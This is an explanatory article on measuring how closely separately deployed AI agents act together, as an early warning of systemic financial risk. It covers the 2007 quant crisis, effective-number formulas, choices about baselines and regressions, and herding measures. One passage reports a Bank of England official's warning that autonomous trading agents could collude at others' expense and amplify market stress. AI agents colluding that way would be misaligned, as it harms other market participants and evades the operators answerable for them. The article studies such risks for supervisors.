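# Measuring live correlation among deployed AI agents as a warning of systemic risk

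## Why separately run agents can act as one

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders, rather than only answering questions. Firms deploy their agents separately and for their own purposes, but agents that share a model, a news feed or a set of rules may act alike without anyone arranging it. A sale that is safe for one agent to make could crash a market if thousands of agents make it in the same minute. Measuring live correlation means estimating, while the agents are running, how closely their actions move together, so that a regulator or a firm has some warning. Most of the tools come from finance, where funds that traded by computer model had this problem long before today's AI agents existed.

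### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, a group of hedge funds lost a great deal of money in three days. At first, the wider market hardly moved. Most were quantitative "market-neutral" funds, which used computer models to pick some shares to buy and others to sell short (borrow and sell, hoping to buy them back at a lower price). Each fund kept the two sides in balance so that the effects of a general rise or fall in the market would cancel out.

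Khandani and Lo (2007) reconstructed the week in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* The funds took heavy losses on Tuesday the 7th and Wednesday the 8th. On Thursday the S&P 500 index fell nearly 3 percent and most of the funds kept losing money, which their design should have prevented. Prices reversed much of their movement on Friday, but many funds had already cut their positions, so they took the losses and missed some of the recovery. Press reports the following week put month-to-date losses at 5 to 30 percent at firms with some of the best records in the industry. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", although under a normal distribution even one such day would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe.

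In Khandani and Lo's explanation, a large firm, probably one with several lines of business, had to liquidate a market-neutral portfolio quickly, perhaps because losses on mortgage debt had led its lenders to demand more collateral. Its trades pushed down the prices of shares it had owned and pushed up the prices of shares it had sold short. Other funds had used similar methods to build similar portfolios, so they lost money on both their long and short positions, and the funds with the largest overlap lost the most. Those losses triggered the funds' own stop-loss and debt-reduction rules, and the resulting sales moved prices further against everyone who held the same positions.

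*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, a second study by Khandani and Lo (2011), used transactions data and put the start earlier. Its simulations pointed to a small unwind on 1 August, between 10:45 and 11:30 am, and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the open until 1 pm. From 8 August, some market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell, temporarily withdrew their capital just as the funds needed someone to trade with.

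No single fund could have predicted this from its own books. Each fund's portfolio typically held several hundred positions and looked well diversified, and its rules for cutting risk were sensible for a fund selling alone. But the fund did not know how many others held the same positions and would sell on the same signal. Khandani and Lo list a "general lack of awareness" of this crowding among the likely causes, and hedge funds had strong commercial reasons to keep their positions secret.

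The two economists could not get the positions either, even after the event. They simulated a stand-in strategy that each day bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and sold short the best, and found that it captured that week's losses. They called their hypotheses tentative and asked readers to be sceptical, so the forced sale remains an inference, though a well-supported one. In a forecast that bears directly on the case for measurement, they expected another forced sale in the near future to do less damage, because market participants now knew more about the sector's size.

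### Who acts, and what they have in common

An AI agent has more latitude than the programs hedge funds ran in 2007, which followed a fixed strategy. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes three things that an agent adds to its underlying language model. The user sets the goal, but the agent works out the means and changes them as new information arrives. It can use software tools and recruit other AI systems. It also acts directly on outside systems, starting transactions and making payments.

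An agent's operator is the firm or person that deploys it and answers for what it does. The provider is the company that supplies the underlying model. Often a third company adapts the model to a particular trade before the operator gets it. The agent population is all the agents acting in one market, whoever operates them. Reed and colleagues point out that no one along this chain has complete information, because the developer of a model does not know how customers will use it, and the customers may not know its weaknesses. Operators also don't know what other operators' agents are doing, just as firms in 2007 didn't know what other firms were doing.

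Pairwise correlation is the usual measure of how closely two agents' actions move together. It ranges from -1, where one agent always does the opposite of the other, through 0, where their actions have no tendency to move together, to 1, where they always move together. It can rise above zero for four reasons.

The most obvious reason separately run agents can act as one is that they share a model. Copies of the same model tend to make the same decision in the same situation, even when different firms run them. Researchers call a market that relies on one model, or on a few very similar ones, a monoculture. Reed and colleagues note that an agent built by an outside company may also have a very different tolerance for risk from the firm using it, and that the difference is hard to spot or correct. A cautious pension fund and an aggressive trading house that use the same model could therefore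 end up with the same appetite for risk, which neither chose. Copies can also fail together. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as examples of how trouble at one supplier could disrupt many firms at once.

Agents built on different models may still act alike because they read the same inputs, such as a news service, price feed or credit rating. A false report on a popular feed is a common shock, a single event that reaches many agents at once. Much of this agreement is desirable, since most agents should take it into account when a central bank raises interest rates.

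Agents can also act alike because they run under similar rules, meaning the operator's written instructions, the cap on losses and the list of permitted assets. Rules like these caused much of the damage in August 2007, because they forced funds to sell shares regardless of what their models predicted. The rules may be even more uniform among AI agents if an intermediary sells the same template to fifty operators.

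The last reason is that agents influence one another, with or without exchanging messages. For example, one agent's sale lowers a price, the lower price reaches another agent's limit for selling, and that agent's sale lowers the price again. This can make agents act alike even if they share no model, feed or rulebook. The effect builds up only while the agents are all running, so testing each one on its own would miss it.

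All four causes probably played some part in August 2007: similar strategies, the same share prices, similar stop-loss rules, and a chain of sales working through the market. A high correlation alone is therefore not enough to identify its cause.

### Why more agents do not bring more safety

When agents decide independently, their individual decisions cancel out in a large enough group. A short calculation shows how little correlation it takes to prevent this.

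Take N agents and write a_i for the action of agent i in some short interval, for instance the value of what it buys minus what it sells. Suppose that each agent's action has the same variance, s^2, and write rho for the average of the pairwise correlations over all pairs. The covariance of two agents' actions is then rho s^2 on average. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the individual variances plus the covariances of all the ordered pairs, and there are N(N - 1) such pairs. Dividing the sum by N to get the average action divides its variance by N^2:

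Var(average) = [N s^2 + N(N - 1) rho s^2] / N^2

which rearranges to

Var(average) = (1 - rho) s^2 / N + rho s^2

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't depend on N. With 1,000 agents, the sum contains 1,000 variances and 999,000 covariances, so the covariances can make up most of the total even when each is tiny.

When rho is positive, each agent's action can be split into a part of its own, with variance (1 - rho) s^2, and a part shared by all agents, with variance rho s^2. Averaging over many agents shrinks their own parts toward zero but leaves the common part unchanged, because it is the same for every agent. Khandani and Lo drew a similar conclusion from the losses of 2007, which in their view implied "a growing common component" in the sector.

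The unpredictability of individual agents therefore does not protect against a whole population suddenly moving in one direction. Reed and colleagues stress that an agent's actions are hard to foresee because it chooses its own means and its behaviour drifts with use. But erratic behaviour peculiar to one agent averages out across the population.

The effective number of agents puts this into a single figure. It is the number of fully independent agents that, trading the same total volume between them, would vary as much in total as the real population does. Independent agents numbering N_eff would have an average with variance s^2 / N_eff, and setting this equal to the expression above gives

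N_eff = N / (1 + (N - 1) rho)

Suppose 1,000 agents each buy or sell one share a minute with equal probability. Two agents make the same choice with probability (1 + rho) / 2. The typical net order below is the standard deviation of purchases minus sales.

| rho | How often two agents agree | Typical net order, in shares | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 105 | 91 |
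| 0.05 | 52.5% | 226 | about 20 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 548 | about 3.3 |

At rho = 0.05, two agents agree only slightly more often than two coins would, so anyone watching just that pair would need a long record to notice the correlation. But the whole market faces orders seven times as lopsided as independent agents would produce, and the 1,000 agents amount to only about 20 independent ones. Adding more agents hardly raises that effective number, which is about 17 with 100 agents and still just under 20 with 10,000, because it cannot exceed 1 / rho.

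The formula also gives the right answer when the effective number of agents is obvious. Suppose ten providers each supply 100 agents, agents from the same provider always act identically, and agents from different providers act independently. The 1,000 agents then act as ten. Each agent has a correlation of 1 with 99 of the other 999 and of 0 with the rest, so rho is 99/999, or about 0.099, and the formula gives an effective number of exactly 10.

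The calculation treats all agents as equally large, but in a real market one operator may trade as much as a thousand others, in which case the trades need to be weighted by size. An average can also hide a small group of highly correlated agents among many weakly correlated ones. A more serious problem is that rho can change. A value measured in a quiet month may be a poor guide to rho when all the agents hit their limits at once, which is when it matters. A large swing in orders is also dangerous only if the market cannot absorb it. The withdrawal of market-making capital on 8 August 2007 made the same amount of selling more harmful than it would have been a week earlier.

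### Why supervisors care

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* in April 2025 that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take "increasingly correlated positions" and act similarly under stress, which would amplify a shock. The Bank said ordinary supervision might not catch this because firms' collective behaviour can threaten the system even when supervisors have the risks at each firm under control. For example, a bank examiner who had visited every quantitative fund in July 2007 might have found nothing wrong with any of them.

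Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, told members of parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He said one risk that could develop was herding, where more participants act in the same direction than would if they chose independently. In March 2026 the committee still found little evidence that the financial system was using advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, but it expected the risks to grow, possibly fast.

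Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized this as a "wait-and-see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, disagreed in a letter covered by Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). She wrote that the Bank was running scenario analyses and simulations and working with other countries' authorities on how agents might affect trading, with herding as a focus of the tests. She later proposed guardrails for agents in her June speech, *Agents of change* (2026).

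Hall gave a sharper warning on 11 November 2026 in a speech to a workshop on quantitative finance, which the Bank of England published as *Principals and Agents*. He said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity, the service that market makers withdrew in August 2007, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Agents that collude settle into a joint strategy that profits them at others' expense. This differs from sharing models or rules, but it too could make their actions move together.

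Eight days later the committee met and discussed agents in payments as well as in markets. Some companies abroad had launched agents that act for consumers, and some banks had restricted those agents' access to customers' accounts. The Bank of England records the committee's view that even agents working exactly as intended could, through "common responses to information or incentives", speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave firms and authorities less time to react. For example, an agent might move a household's savings to a safer bank after reading a bad headline, as it was designed to do. If a million agents responded to the same headline that way, they could cause a run on the bank before its managers had time to respond.

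The committee also judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions still appeared limited, and that someone would need to assess whether system-wide safeguards were adequate. These judgements concern what could happen, and none rests on a published measurement of correlation among working agents. The older mechanism, however, can already be seen among hedge funds. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes hedge funds in many government bond markets as heavily indebted and following similar strategies, and cites market intelligence that their debt reduction had contributed to a rise in French bond yields. The effects on other markets were limited that time.

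As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to measure correlation among AI agents live. The Bank has described simulations. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates national financial authorities, found that these authorities' monitoring of AI was "still at an early stage", with gaps in the data.

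## Deciding what to record and what counts as too much agreement

Whoever calculates rho must first decide what counts as an agent, which actions to record, how long each time window should be and how much agreement would be normal. Each decision can change rho a great deal, and none has a single correct answer.

### Who counts as one agent

A supervisor can group the same trades by account, by operator or by model version. Suppose one firm runs identical agents in 200 of a market's 1,000 accounts, 800 independent operators hold one account each, and every account trades the same volume. Grouping by account gives a rho of about 0.04 and an effective number of agents of about 25. Grouping by operator gives 801 independent agents and a rho of zero, and the firm with 200 accounts looks no more important than any other operator.

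Weighting the operators by size corrects this. When independent agents have shares w_i of the total volume, their effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. The large firm has a share of 0.2 and each of the others has 0.001, so the sum is 0.04 + 0.0008 and the effective number is again about 25.

Researchers who studied human fund managers faced the same choice. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny had data on 769 American funds run by only 341 managers, so they counted managers. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), who review this and similar work in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, point out that a count of buyers and sellers shows no imbalance when the two sides are equal in number, even if the buyers want far more stock. Weighting by money lets the largest managers dominate the result. This is mostly desirable when measuring systemic risk, because large orders move prices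 more. But a money-weighted figure could miss thousands of small agents starting to act alike, so it makes sense to calculate both the count and the weighted figure.

The operator of an AI agent may not be the one whose judgement determines its decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 156 employers that screened applicants with models from one vendor, pymetrics. Forty-two of those models worked for more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one of these models at one company was bound to be rejected at the others using it. A list of employers would not show which of them shared a model.

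A model's behaviour can also change between versions, so recording its name isn't enough. In the shopping experiments of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Google's update of Gemini 2.5 Flash from a preview to the official release shifted market share between products and switched the model's preference from items in the bottom row of the page to those in the top row. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) cites earlier research that found coding agents' favourite software libraries also change between model versions. The safest record therefore includes the account, the operator and the exact model version for every action, so that an analyst can later group actions by any of the three.

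### What counts as the same action

Two agents can agree under one description of their actions and disagree under another. The table gives a narrow and a broad way to code actions in four settings.

| Setting | What the agents respond to | Narrow coding | Broad coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | The same share in the same minute | Value of buy orders minus sell orders | Net buyer, net seller or neither, across a whole sector |
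| Purchasing | The same request and product list | Exact product chosen | Brand, or position on the page |
| Hiring | The same applicant | Score from 0 to 1 | Recommend or reject |
| Software maintenance | The same task or security notice | Full list of packages added, removed or updated | Whether the agent used one particular package |

A strict definition of agreement can hide overlap that matters. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026), three coding agents received the same 50 programming tasks in each of four languages and declared the outside packages their programs needed. If two agents agree only when their lists match exactly, one extra package counts as disagreement. Yet one package for handling data files appeared in 65 of the roughly 150 C++ projects. If that package had a security flaw, all 65 projects would be exposed to it, even if the rest of their lists differed.

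Broad coding, by contrast, can overstate agreement, since two agents that choose at random between only two options agree half the time. It also discards how far apart the agents' scores were. The hiring vendor recommended anyone who scored above 0.5, so if only the recommendation is recorded, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 count as disagreement, while 0.51 and 0.99 count as agreement.

A sensible rule is to code the action at the level where the harm would occur. A bank run harms a bank because depositors' agents withdraw money from it, and where they send the money makes little difference to the bank. For shopping agents, it may be worth coding both the product and its position on the page, because two agents that always pick from the top row will buy different products when the shop shuffles the page and the same product when it doesn't.

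A record of trading should also include orders, not just completed trades. Every completed purchase is someone else's sale, so the traders in a market cannot all be net buyers at once. Bikhchandani and Sharma conclude that a group under study must not be too large a part of the market, and they give a group holding 80 percent of a stock as an example of one that is too large. If AI agents came to do nearly all the trading, their completed trades would have to offset one another, and the measured correlation would fall toward zero however alike the agents were. Buy and sell orders don't have to balance. The record should include inaction too, because some of the damage in August 2007 came from market makers who stopped offering to trade, and a list of completed trades would show that only as a gap.

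### How long the window should be

If a headline leads one agent to sell after 5 seconds and another after 40, the two sales never fall in the same one-second window but usually fall in the same five-minute window. Correlations therefore tend to rise with the length of the window, including those that come from slow common causes.

Pindyck and Rotemberg (1988), in *The Excess Co-Movement of Commodity Prices*, found a large effect of this kind in the prices of seven unrelated goods, including wheat, copper and cocoa, from 1960 to 1985. Ten of the 21 pairs had a correlation above 0.1 when measured with monthly price changes, and 19 had a correlation above 0.2 when measured with annual changes.

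Bikhchandani and Sharma suggest setting the time window according to how often participants trade. A quarter is too long for a share that managers trade every month, because buying and selling within the quarter cancel out. Agents that trade every few seconds need windows of seconds or minutes. In August 2007, the first forced sale that Khandani and Lo inferred took 45 minutes, so a daily total would have blurred it.

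Long windows also leave fewer observations, about 25 annual changes in Pindyck and Rotemberg's data against about 300 monthly ones. An analyst can get more by overlapping the windows, for example by starting a new one-year window every month. But neighbouring windows then share most of their data, and an ordinary significance test will treat them as independent evidence. Pindyck and Rotemberg simulated 15,000 sets of uncorrelated prices to learn how much correlation the overlap alone would produce. A live indicator that recalculates an hourly figure every minute would need a similar correction.

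Outside trading, it often makes more sense to compare what different models decided about the same case, such as one job applicant, than what they decided in the same hour. The hiring vendor kept each applicant's test results for 330 days and reused them for new applications, so two rejections many months apart could rest on the same data.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Agents often agree because they are right. An indicator that treated all agreement as dangerous would peak when every agent had correctly understood the news. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) makes this point about language models that check one another's judgements. Their agreement can mean that they are correct or that they have made the same mistake.

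One remedy is to calculate how often two models with the same accuracy would agree if they were independent. Suppose each is right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions. Independent models would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the questions and both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, so they would agree on 68 percent. If the models actually agree on 76 percent, the extra 8 percentage points look like evidence of a shared flaw.

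But suppose that half the questions are easy and both models always get them right. On the other half, each is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the other. Each is still right on 80 percent overall. They agree on all the easy questions and on 0.36 + 0.16 = 52 percent of the hard ones, which averages to 76 percent, so differences in difficulty explain the whole excess.

The correlation between their mistakes shows how much is at stake. Gorbett and colleagues write the chance that both models are wrong as

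P(both wrong) = p1 p2 + rho sqrt[p1 (1 - p1) p2 (1 - p2)]

where p1 and p2 are the models' error rates. Here both are wrong on 16 percent of the hard questions, or 8 percent of all questions, so 0.08 = 0.04 + 0.16 rho, and rho is 0.25. With that correlation, 1,000 such models would have an effective number of about four, although nothing connects them except the difficulty of the questions.

The figure of four still correctly describes the total, because the mistakes do cluster on the hard questions and whoever has to absorb them will bear the full swing. But the raw figure can't show whether replacing some of the models with different ones would help, and in this example it would not. A supervisor therefore needs the raw correlation to judge how large a swing could be, and the excess correlation (what remains after subtracting a stated baseline) to investigate its cause.

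The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured correlation. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities, and the average errors of two models on each item had a correlation of 0.83. Using calculations less sensitive to extreme values, and removing a trend related to the size of the true answer, lowered this to between 0.60 and 0.69. Repeated runs of a single model had a correlation close to zero when each run was measured against the average for that item, because that average already included the large error the runs shared.

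A common environment can make agents behave alike, just as a common difficulty can. In the simulations of *Market-Dependent Communication in Multi-Agent Alpha Generation* (2025), trading agents' strategies had correlations of 0.74 to 0.90 after 21 months. Agents that never communicated ended up about as correlated as those that did, so a high correlation alone would not have been good evidence of collusion.

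The hiring data are harder to interpret. The vendor's models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average. If ten positions each rejected applicants independently at that rate, only about one person in 6,000 would be rejected by all ten, but Bommasani and colleagues found that 4 percent were. Some of the gap must come from applicants who suited these jobs less well, just as some questions are harder than others. They also examined an earlier experiment with 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, where assuming independence predicted the rejections very accurately. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the experimenters wrote those applications themselves and the fictional applicants probably varied less than real ones.

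### How much depends on the comparison

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that any claim of excess agreement depends on the analyst's null model and on which models and questions the analyst compares. A null model describes what the data would look like without the suspected dependence.

Two earlier methods of measuring agreement treat every question as equally hard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the questions that two models both got wrong and counts how often they chose the same wrong answer. With four options, models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time, but on HELM, a standard set of exam questions, they matched about 60 percent of the time. The other method compares how often two models agree across all questions with the rate expected from their accuracies.

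Jo and colleagues added difficulty using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It sets the probability that model j answers question i correctly at

P = Phi(a_i theta_j + d_i)

where theta_j is the model's ability, d_i is higher for easier questions, and a_i is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Phi, the cumulative normal curve, converts the result into a probability. They estimated these quantities from the answers, subtracted the probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and correlated what was left for each pair of models.

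They did this for 72 models on 14,042 HELM questions and for 451 mostly open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 11,994 harder questions. When the baseline included difficulty, strongly positive correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative. One might conclude that monoculture among the HELM models was mostly an illusion.

Their second experiment suggests the opposite. They trained 40 random forests, statistical models that each average many decision trees, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. When they analysed the forests alone, they found almost no excess correlation, although the forests were built alike. As they added other kinds of model to the analysis, correlation appeared among the same 40 forests. A similar pattern appeared among OpenAI's models on HELM. If every model in a sample misses a question, the method can only attribute the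 misses to the question's difficulty. It can detect a shared weakness only if the sample also includes models that get the question right.

In a market where almost every agent ran on one model, the baseline could include the model's tendencies as if they were features of the market, and a live indicator would read low just when monoculture was nearly complete. The comparison therefore needs participants that don't use that model, such as human traders, older trading programs or agents built on unrelated models.

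Making the baseline more detailed does not solve the problem either. Jo and colleagues proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. Their proof gives each question a hidden label listing which models will get it right, which leaves no agreement unexplained. When they used a baseline that allowed the models up to 64 separate kinds of ability, the leftover correlations moved toward zero. They conclude that an analyst should choose the baseline from a theory of how the models behave, then check whether other reasonable baselines give the same answer.

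If the answers differ, the analyst should look for the reason. For the 451 models, a version that allowed for two kinds of ability produced two clusters, which matched the models' makers and families better than any specialism in mathematics or reading. Jo and colleagues took this as evidence of some real monoculture. They could not settle the question for HELM, possibly because its models are too similar.

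Their tests used questions with known answers, and they say that a suitable baseline for richer outputs, such as free text, is still unclear. A trade usually has no known correct answer when it is made. The nearest equivalent of a question's difficulty is the situation that all the agents faced, and regression is the usual way to control for it.

### Correlating what public facts leave unexplained

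A regression estimates how strongly an agent usually responds to each of a list of facts. What the agent does beyond that response is the residual. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use residuals to compare language models, and the same steps would work on live records:

1. For each agent i and window t, record the action a_it and the public facts x_t that the agent could see before the window opened, such as an interest rate decision or an earnings report.
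2. On an earlier stretch of data, fit a separate regression for each agent, a_it = alpha_i + beta_i x_t + r_it. A cautious agent and an aggressive one can then have different coefficients beta_i for the same fact.
3. On later data, use those coefficients to predict each action, and subtract the prediction from what the agent actually did. The remainder is r_it.
4. Correlate the remainders of every pair of agents across the later windows, and average over the pairs. The result is the excess correlation.

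Fresh data matter in the third step because a regression with many facts and few windows partly fits chance patterns. Pindyck and Rotemberg suspected that irrelevant facts had shrunk the residuals in their own sample without shrinking the covariances to match, which makes the remaining correlation look stronger.

Leaving out a relevant fact causes a more basic error. Suppose two agents trade on the same private news service, each with independent noise of the same variance as the news, so their actions have a correlation of 0.5. If the regression includes the news service, the excess correlation is zero. If the supervisor doesn't know about the service, the excess correlation stays at 0.5 and looks like a hidden link between the agents. The missing fact may also be in the agents' own accounts. Ross and colleagues started their simulated traders with identical portfolios, and the traders hit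 their cash limits at similar times whichever model they used.

Economists have argued over an omission of this kind for decades. Pindyck and Rotemberg removed the effects of inflation, industrial production, interest rates, exchange rates, the money supply and share prices, found that commodity prices still moved together, and suggested herd behaviour as a possible reason. Ai, Chatrath and Song (2006), in *On the Comovement of Commodity Prices*, added data on inventories and harvests, which explained most of the shared movement among the highly correlated goods. *Futures Trading and the Excess Co-movement of Commodity Prices* (2017) reopened the question with 184 economic variables and found co-movement that those variables didn't explain and that varied over time. The studies covered different goods and periods, so they don't directly contradict one another, but no set of variables has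 settled the argument.

The regression can also include the right fact in the wrong form. If two agents do nothing until a price falls 5 percent and then sell everything, a straight line will fit both badly in the same places, and those shared errors will appear as excess correlation. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) proves that no test for leftover dependence can be both valid and useful in every situation. The method it recommends also correlates residuals, but it fits flexible curves instead of straight lines, and its validity depends almost entirely on how well those curves fit.

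The most dangerous mistake is to subtract the behaviour one is trying to detect. Suppose that 1,000 agents all sell whenever a price has dropped 2 percent in the past minute. If the regression controls for whether the price has just dropped that far, it will predict every sale, and the excess correlation will be close to zero while the market collapses. The same thing happens if the regression controls for a false public report that misled all the agents. Controlling for prices from the same window as the trades is also a problem, because the trades helped to set those prices.

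A supervisor can guard against this by calculating rho several times, each time allowing for a longer list of facts. Suppose raw rho is 0.30, falls to 0.22 after allowing for confirmed outside news, and falls to 0.03 after also allowing for recent price drops. Most of the agreement would then come from agents reacting to falling prices, which is the loop that did so much damage in August 2007. A supervisor who saw only the 0.03 would be wrongly reassured.

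### What a published indicator must state

A reader can't interpret an excess correlation without knowing the choices behind it. Anyone who publishes one should state:

- which agents it covers, whether it counts accounts, operators or model versions, how it weights them, and which outsiders it uses for comparison;
- how it codes actions, and the length of the window;
- every fact that the regression subtracts, and when the agents could first have seen it;
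- the form of the regression, and the separate periods used to fit it and to measure the residuals;
- the raw correlation, and the excess under at least one other reasonable baseline;
- any change in the agents covered or their model versions since the last reading, with both readings recalculated for the agents present in both.

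## Calculating herding from agents' actions

Several measures of herding require only a record of what each agent did and when, not a regression on public facts. Economists developed most of these measures to study fund managers, but the arithmetic is the same for AI agents. The measures can show that agents acted alike more often than chance would explain, but not that one agent imitated another.

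The list should come from a broker or an exchange where possible, because an agent's own log can be wrong. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, give the fictional example of an agent whose records show 3,000 Nvidia shares while the broker's statement shows 2,800. In their review of studies of trading agents, outside records ranked ninth among ten kinds of evidence by how often the studies recorded them.

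### Counting buyers and sellers

Most studies of herding within a group of investors use a measure that Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny introduced in *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices* (1992). For one asset in one time window, it is

H = |B / N - p| - AF

B is the number of agents that bought more of the asset than they sold, and N is the total number of net buyers and net sellers. The expected share of buyers, p, is the share across all assets in that window, so a general flow of money into the market doesn't count as herding in each asset. The adjustment factor, AF, is the average gap between B / N and p that independent agents would produce by chance.

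Suppose that p is 0.5 and that 70 of 100 active agents buy. The gap between the share buying and p is 0.20. If each agent decided by coin toss, the average gap would be 0.04, so H is 0.20 - 0.04 = 0.16.

If 7 of 10 agents buy, the gap is again 0.20, but chance explains more of it. Ten coin tosses split evenly about 25 percent of the time, six to four 41 percent, and seven to three 23 percent. Weighting every possible gap by its probability gives an adjustment of 0.12, so H is only 0.08.

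A single value of H still depends largely on chance, so analysts average H over many assets and windows. Lakonishok and colleagues found an average of 0.027 for American pension fund managers between 1985 and 1989. They interpreted this to mean that, if p were 0.5, about 52.7 percent of managers would trade a typical stock in one direction and 47.3 percent in the other. The average was 0.061 for the smallest companies and 0.016 for the largest.

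Those figures came from quarterly holdings. *Herding of Institutional Traders* (Kremer, 2011) came much closer to a live calculation by using the trades that financial institutions must report to Germany's financial regulator. The data covered 1,120 institutions from July 2006 to March 2009 and identified the institution behind every trade. Daily herding averaged 1.4 percent overall, but 5.2 percent among the 30 most active institutions when they traded Germany's 30 largest shares.

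Kremer also calculated buy herding and sell herding separately, by averaging H over the cases where B / N was above p and over those where it was below. In the 30 largest shares, sell herding averaged 3.5 percent after the financial crisis began in August 2007, compared with 2.9 percent for buy herding. A supervisor worried about forced sales would want this split, because a combined average can stay flat while herding shifts from buying to selling.

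The herding estimate depended heavily on knowing who made each trade. Many earlier studies had only anonymous trades. To imitate them, Kremer dropped the smaller trades and treated each remaining one as if a different institution had made it, which raised average herding from 1.4 to 4.6 percent. In such data, an institution that splits one purchase into 50 trades looks like 50 institutions that agree. Agents can also split orders, so a supervisor needs an identifier for each agent and must add up its trades before counting it as a buyer or a seller.

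### Where the count goes wrong

For monitoring systemic risk, the most serious fault of the Lakonishok measure is that it can miss a market-wide rush to buy or sell. If 90 of every 100 agents sell every asset in the same minute, the share of buyers is 0.10 both in each asset and in the market as a whole (p). The gap is therefore zero, and subtracting the adjustment factor leaves H at about -0.02. Taking p from an earlier, calmer period avoids this. With a p of 0.5, the gap is 0.40 and the adjustment factor is 0.04, so H for the same minute is 0.36.

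The measure also understates herding, especially when few agents are active. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 70 percent chance of buying, while p is 0.5. The share of buyers almost never falls below half, so chance raises the gap as much as it lowers it, and the average gap stays at 0.20. The formula still subtracts 0.04 to correct for chance. With 10 agents, it subtracts 0.12 from an average gap of 0.21. The same tendency to buy therefore gives a herding value of 0.16 with 100 agents and about 0.09 with 10.

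Frey, Herbst and Walter simulated this effect in *Measuring Mutual Fund Herding* (2014). When they shifted the probability of buying by 15 percentage points, the measure gave 3.3 percent with 5 traders, 7.0 percent with 20 and 9.4 percent with 50. Jurkatis proved in *Why you should not use the LSV herding measure* (2022) that the bias is downward under much more general conditions, if p is known. In his simulations, the measure understated herding by 20 to 100 percent.

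This bias is harder to handle than a constant one because it changes with the number of active agents. If the reading doubles after a market opens, the cause may be that more agents are active, not that they have become more alike. Jurkatis found a similar effect when he simulated traders who did not herd. They decided independently but were more likely to buy some assets than others, as they might be after good news about one company. The measure was 2.6 percent with 10 traders per asset and 5.6 percent with 100, although the traders' tendencies were the same.

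Frey and colleagues proposed a correction that uses squares instead of absolute values:

H2 = [(B - pN)^2 - N p (1 - p)] / [N (N - 1)]

Here N p (1 - p) is the variance the number of buyers would have if the agents were independent. The analyst averages H2 over many assets and takes the square root. For agents with a 70 percent chance of buying, H2 averages 0.04 whether 10 or 100 of them are active. The square root is 0.20, which equals the true tilt.

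The correction also converts directly into rho. H2 estimates the average covariance between two agents' decisions to buy, so dividing it by p (1 - p) gives their correlation. Suppose agents buy 70% of the time in half the assets and 30% of the time in the rest, so p is 0.5. Then H2 is 0.04, rho is 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.16, and the effective number of agents among 100 is about six.

The choice of formula can change where herding appears strongest, as well as how much of it is measured. In Frey and colleagues' data on German mutual funds from 1998 to 2004, the original measure averaged 4.4 percent and the corrected one 16.0 percent. Herding was strongest in the largest companies' shares under the original measure, but in the smallest companies' shares under the corrected one. Fewer funds traded the smallest companies' shares, so the original measure was more biased there.

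Frey and colleagues' correction assumes that all agents share the same tilted probability for an asset and then decide independently. Jurkatis objects that real herding may involve only some of the agents, whose decisions also depend on one another, in which case the corrected figure can be too high or too low. *The bias in a standard measure of herding* (Bellando, 2012) showed that a full correction depends on quantities nobody can observe. A related paper by Bellando, *Measuring herding intensity*, concludes that the true value lies between the original measure and Frey and colleagues' version. Publishing the two measures as a range would be sensible, although that range is very wide for the German funds.

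Jurkatis recommends using the original measure only to test whether the numbers of buyers vary more than they would if trades were independent, and other tests are better at detecting this. In his simulations, the binomial variance test usually detected herding most often. It divides (B - pN)^2 by N p (1 - p) for each asset and adds up the results. An asset with no herding contributes about 1 on average. If p is 0.5, 70 buyers among 100 contribute 400 / 25 = 16, which is far more than chance would explain, but 7 among 10 contribute only 4 / 2.5 = 1.6.

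All these versions ignore the size of trades. If 70 agents buy one share each and 30 agents sell ten each, the count shows a buying herd, even though the agents together sell 230 more shares than they buy. Lakonishok and colleagues therefore also calculated the value of purchases minus the value of sales, divided by the total value of both. If every share trades at the same price, that ratio is (70 - 300) / 370 = -0.62 in this example.

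Another remedy is the economist Russ Wermers's portfolio-change measure, which appears in *A New Measure of Herding and Empirical Evidence*. It correlates changes in each asset's percentage of each fund's portfolio. But these percentages also change when prices do, so two funds that own the same rising stock can seem to be herding even if neither has traded.

### Whether agents follow one another

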